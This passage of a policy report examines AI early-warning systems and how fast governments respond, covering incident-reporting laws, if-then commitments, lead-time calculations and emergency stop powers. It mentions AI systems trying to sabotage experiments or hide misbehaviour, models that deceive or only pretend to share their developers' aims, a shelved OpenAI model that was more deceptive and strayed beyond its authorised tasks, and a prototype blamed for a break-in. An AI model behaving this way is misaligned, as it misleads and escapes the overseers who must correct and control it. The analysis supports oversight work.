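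In June and September 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought officials and companies together to work through imaginary security incidents involving AI. In January 2025 it published a guide, drawing on these exercises, to how companies and government should share information. The guide does not measure how long participants took to recognise a problem or agree on who should act, and an estimate of institutional lag would need those times.

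The break-in at Hugging Face would suit such a measurement well. Organisers could give officials the messages and alerts from May to July 2026 in order, without revealing the outcome, and record when each official would have demanded an explanation from OpenAI. They would also have to include sequences of similar alerts that did not lead to an incident, because otherwise an official who demanded an explanation every time would get a perfect score.

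## Proposed warning systems and whether warnings lead to action

A warning about AI shortens institutional lag only if somebody with the power to respond sees it in time and acts on it. Most proposed warning systems specify a signal to watch, but fewer specify who must act on it. Most alarms about rare events are false, so the consequences of responding to a false alarm also matter.

### What governments could measure

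*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they measure inflation or road traffic. Officials would track benchmark results, published research and the computing power used for new systems, and would test products on sale for faults such as bias. One example is Gender Shades, a 2018 project which found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. Governments would need to repeat such tests to see whether products were improving.

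Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without monitoring, surprises would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They wanted governments to monitor AI using only information available to an ordinary customer. Companies could hardly obstruct such a system, but it would miss unreleased models, such as the prototype mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The proposal also sets no threshold at which officials must respond.

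Much of the evidence about self-accelerating AI research exists only inside companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 things to measure there. Some, such as how researchers spend their time, show how much of the work AI has taken over. Others concern oversight, including which actions AI systems may take without human approval and how often they try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. Companies would also check AI-written work for faults later and group the results by how closely people had reviewed it. This would help correct for error reports that count only what reviewers catch.

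Any one of these measures can mislead. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, so computing takes 80% of its research budget. If chip prices double and nothing else changes, the share rises to 89%, even though AI does no more of the research. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. They would worry, for example, if AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while faults in its work became more common.

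Companies may not want to share these data, so the paper suggests confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry totals. Totals could show that companies were speeding one another up, but they could also hide one company that was moving much faster than the rest.

Another proposal is to put independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring this, and he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Giving evaluators access does not ensure that the public learns what they find. Anthropic, for example, removed important evidence from METR's October assessment before publication. A government with a legal right to the full version would at least know what the evaluators had found.

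### Telling defenders before the public

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability during training may be the only one who knows about it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, adapts a practice from cybersecurity, where researchers report a software flaw privately so that others can fix it before it becomes public. Developers, outside testers and independent researchers would report dangerous abilities to a government coordinator, which would pass serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the harm.

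In the paper's hypothetical example, a company finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency confirms this, and officials use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves almost nothing with it, largely because the defenders had that year to prepare. One estimate puts open models four months behind the best closed ones. If the hostile state were only that far behind, the defenders would have a third of the time.

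Companies may avoid reporting because a report could leak trade secrets, damage their reputation or invite an investigation. Testing for some abilities could also break the law, for instance if a model worked out classified nuclear information. But if the duty to report is vague, companies that fear punishment may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. The paper recommends clearer definitions and a common way of ranking reports by urgency.

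The United States briefly had part of such a system. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the government's current testing regime is voluntary and that the centre running it has a budget of about $10 million a year.

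### Reports after something has gone wrong

California and the EU already require companies to report some incidents. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most capable models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law's definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are more useful for early warning because they can arrive before any incident, although the state still depends on the company's own judgement.

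The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. The Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, but this requirement will have little effect until the postponed rules defining those systems apply.

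These deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident. After the July break-in, a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public. Incident reports can warn other companies and show regulators a pattern, but they do not help a company notice its own problem sooner.

### Responses agreed in advance

Under an if-then commitment, a developer that finds a specified ability in a model must have specified safeguards in place or delay the model. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could guide someone with no specialist training, but with perhaps $50,000 and six months, to a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get such advice and that terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal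 the model.

People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still accept the commitment, because it requires little more than testing if the ability never appears. Since developers must rely on substitute tests, Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by adding safeguards when the tests suggest the ability is near. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, but openly acknowledges its limits, including that it suits sudden catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents.

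Liu's triggers are designed for gradual changes in work. Crossing a threshold could lead to advance notice for workers, retraining partly funded by employers, or a faster competition review. Liu expects companies to manipulate the figures and recommends independent checks and regular revision of the thresholds. But a warehouse could avoid the trigger without falsifying anything. If its robots' hours rose by 18% a year and its workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by 9% a year, it would stay below both limits. After three years, the robots would be working 64% more hours and the workers 25% fewer. An additional threshold covering several years would catch this.

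The proposals differ most in who must act and what a mistake would cost.

| Design | Signal | Who sees it first | What triggers a response | Who may act | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government monitoring | Public data and tests of products on sale | Officials | No fixed level | Government | A wasted study or grant |
| Measures of automated research | Staff time, spending, faults and sabotage attempts | The company | No fixed level | The company, or government if it has the data and the power | Unnecessary checks that slow research |
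| Coordinated disclosure | A dangerous ability found in a test | The finder | The coordinator judges the report serious | Agencies and companies able to defend | Officials' time and a possible leak |
| Incident reporting | Actual harm or a serious breach | The company | An event that meets the legal definition | Regulators, within their existing powers | Mostly paperwork |
| If-then commitments | Tests showing that an ability is near | The company and its testers | A threshold set in advance | The company, unless a law backs the commitment | A delayed or restricted product |
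| Liu's triggers | Operating hours of robots and workers | The company | A set change within a year | Labour and competition agencies | A needless review or unneeded retraining |

Incident reporting is law, and companies have used voluntary if-then commitments since late 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute carries out part of the monitoring proposal and goes further by testing some models before release. Companies and outside researchers already produce a few of the 14 research measures, mostly test results. The full disclosure system and Liu's triggers have not been put into practice. Neither has the proposal in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) that ministries and courts automatically restrict or suspend their own AI systems after certain warning signs.

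### A lead-time budget

A lead-time budget shows how early a trigger must go off. Suppose a government needs one month to detect a dangerous trend, one to verify it, two to decide on a response and three to implement it. The ability keeps growing throughout those seven months, so the trigger must sit below the danger level by a factor of

2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

If models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the government would have to start responding when the horizon is still about 3.8 times shorter than the dangerous level. For example, if models became dangerous at 100 hours, the response would have to start at 26 hours. The 100-hour threshold is arbitrary, but public models had already reached 27 hours by November 2026.

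| Total delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Seven months | 2 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 22 months, as in the imaginary insurance case | 8.8 | 69 | about 2,000 |

With a 22-month delay and a 3.6-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be set at about an hour and a half, a level that models passed in 2025. A trigger that low would produce false alarms for years if progress slowed or the danger level turned out to be higher than expected. Reducing the delay therefore also lets the government wait for better evidence. Monitoring and disclosure can shorten detection and verification, and an if-then commitment can shorten the decision. Emergency powers that cut the total delay to six weeks would let the government set the trigger at 77 hours.

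However, a factor of 1.3 is too small for two reasons, the first of which is measurement error. For one model, the upper end of METR's uncertainty range was 2.3 times the central estimate. Allowing for an error of that size lowers the trigger from 77 hours to about 33 with emergency powers, and from 26 hours to about 11 without them.

Ability also arrives in jumps, with each new model. If a company trains a new model every six months, each will have about 3.2 times the time horizon of the one before. A model at 70 hours would not set off an alarm, but its successor would reach about 220 hours. Even a government that responds quickly would need tests during training to catch this jump.

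### Commitments that changed

A company that sets its own conditions for pausing can change them, and it has the most reason to do so just before they are met. In 2024 Karnofsky cited Anthropic's promise to pause development or release if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

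The forum post *retroactive if then commitments* suggests a way to notice when standards shift, which is to consider what triggers people would have written in 2020. Its proposed examples are signs that AI is deceptive or only pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since shown such signs, or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause.

This is a fair test of whether people have grown used to warning signs, but old triggers can be badly chosen. Karnofsky expected many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 to look ill-conceived within a year or two. A law could address both concerns by letting companies revise a threshold only with an outside body's approval and only for models they have not started to train.

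Karnofsky suggests an escape clause to deal with rivals who do not stop. A company would be released from its commitment if a developer that had made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model. But Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one company that refused to join could release all the others. Karnofsky accepts that voluntary commitments will not be enough, and expects regulation and probably international coordination to be necessary.

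### Two decisions to hold back

The clearest public case of a test result stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

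The warning kept the model from reaching customers. But a company can still use a shelved model internally, and the July break-in began inside OpenAI. Outsiders also cannot tell whether other models had similar results and passed.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Amodei might extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new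 advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

These decisions show that a leading company will sometimes slow down without a law or an accident. They are weak evidence that triggers are effective, because Anthropic described the training delay as a choice to meet a higher standard rather than a response to a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

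The delay may also do little to reduce the dangers of AI in general. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which it considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Its engineers still gain six weeks to prepare protections for the new model before it exists, which could matter a great deal if someone tries to steal it.

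Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into better capabilities. Amodei wants a law requiring such a waiting period, initially set at 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives median estimates of the effects of both waiting periods if they applied throughout the automation of AI research, and stresses that the estimates for the longer period are very uncertain.

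| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week wait could have a larger effect than a six-week training delay because it would slow every round of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would resume development only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

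Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so America could not safely slow down for years on its own. Nobody has shown that an agreement to slow down jointly is achievable. For now, Amodei points to a more modest step, an agreement between America and China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026, applies the same commitments to several rivals at once. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At its launch, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry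 accord*).

The first deadlines came on 3 December. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that the government's task force and company leaders had agreed on dates for four of the Accord's goals. The companies must hire external auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

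The Accord came 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the deadline for hiring auditors falls 163 days after it. This is far quicker than the EU AI Act, but if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 2.8-fold in 163 days. The audits will also take time after the auditors are hired, and because the control standards are due later, auditors may start work before anyone has agreed what they should check.

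Under Liu's test, the Accord does not end the response stage, because it changes no enforceable obligation. The Federal Trade Commission might still take action for deception against a company that advertised audits it never carried out.

Kornbluh argues that the industry has promised to police itself since a 2024 summit in Seoul, with poor results. Kornbluh wants a statute with firm deadlines and default rules that apply automatically if an agency misses a deadline, a method Congress has used for hazardous waste. Delay usually postpones rules instead, as when the EU put off the AI Act rules that depended on unfinished standards. A default would have applied a simple, strict rule until the standards were ready. That would have given companies a reason to help finish the standards, but it could also have punished companies for delays they had not caused.

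Other proposals in Congress would add deadlines and outside checks. Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use, so it could cover prototypes like the one in the July break-in.

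### Powers to stop a model quickly

A government could hardly respond within six weeks unless officials already had the power to act. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release, internal use or training of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power, but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature.

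Officials could abuse such a power by blocking a company that had criticised the government, or by demanding political changes to a model in return for approval. An independent agency might not prevent this. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Even an honest mistake could be expensive if hospitals or banks relied on the model.

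Some limits on the power would add little delay. An order could apply to a single model, state the test result that justified it, and lapse after 30 days unless a court renewed it. The court would review the order while the model was already stopped, so the review would not add to the six weeks. Requiring an outside tester to confirm the danger first would offer stronger protection but use up some of the time saved.

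Italy's ten-day order against ChatGPT shows that a regulator can act this fast, at least on privacy. Open models are harder to deal with because a developer that expected an order might publish its model's weights early, much as investors rushed to sell before China's trading halts. The power to issue such orders would therefore have to cover models before release.
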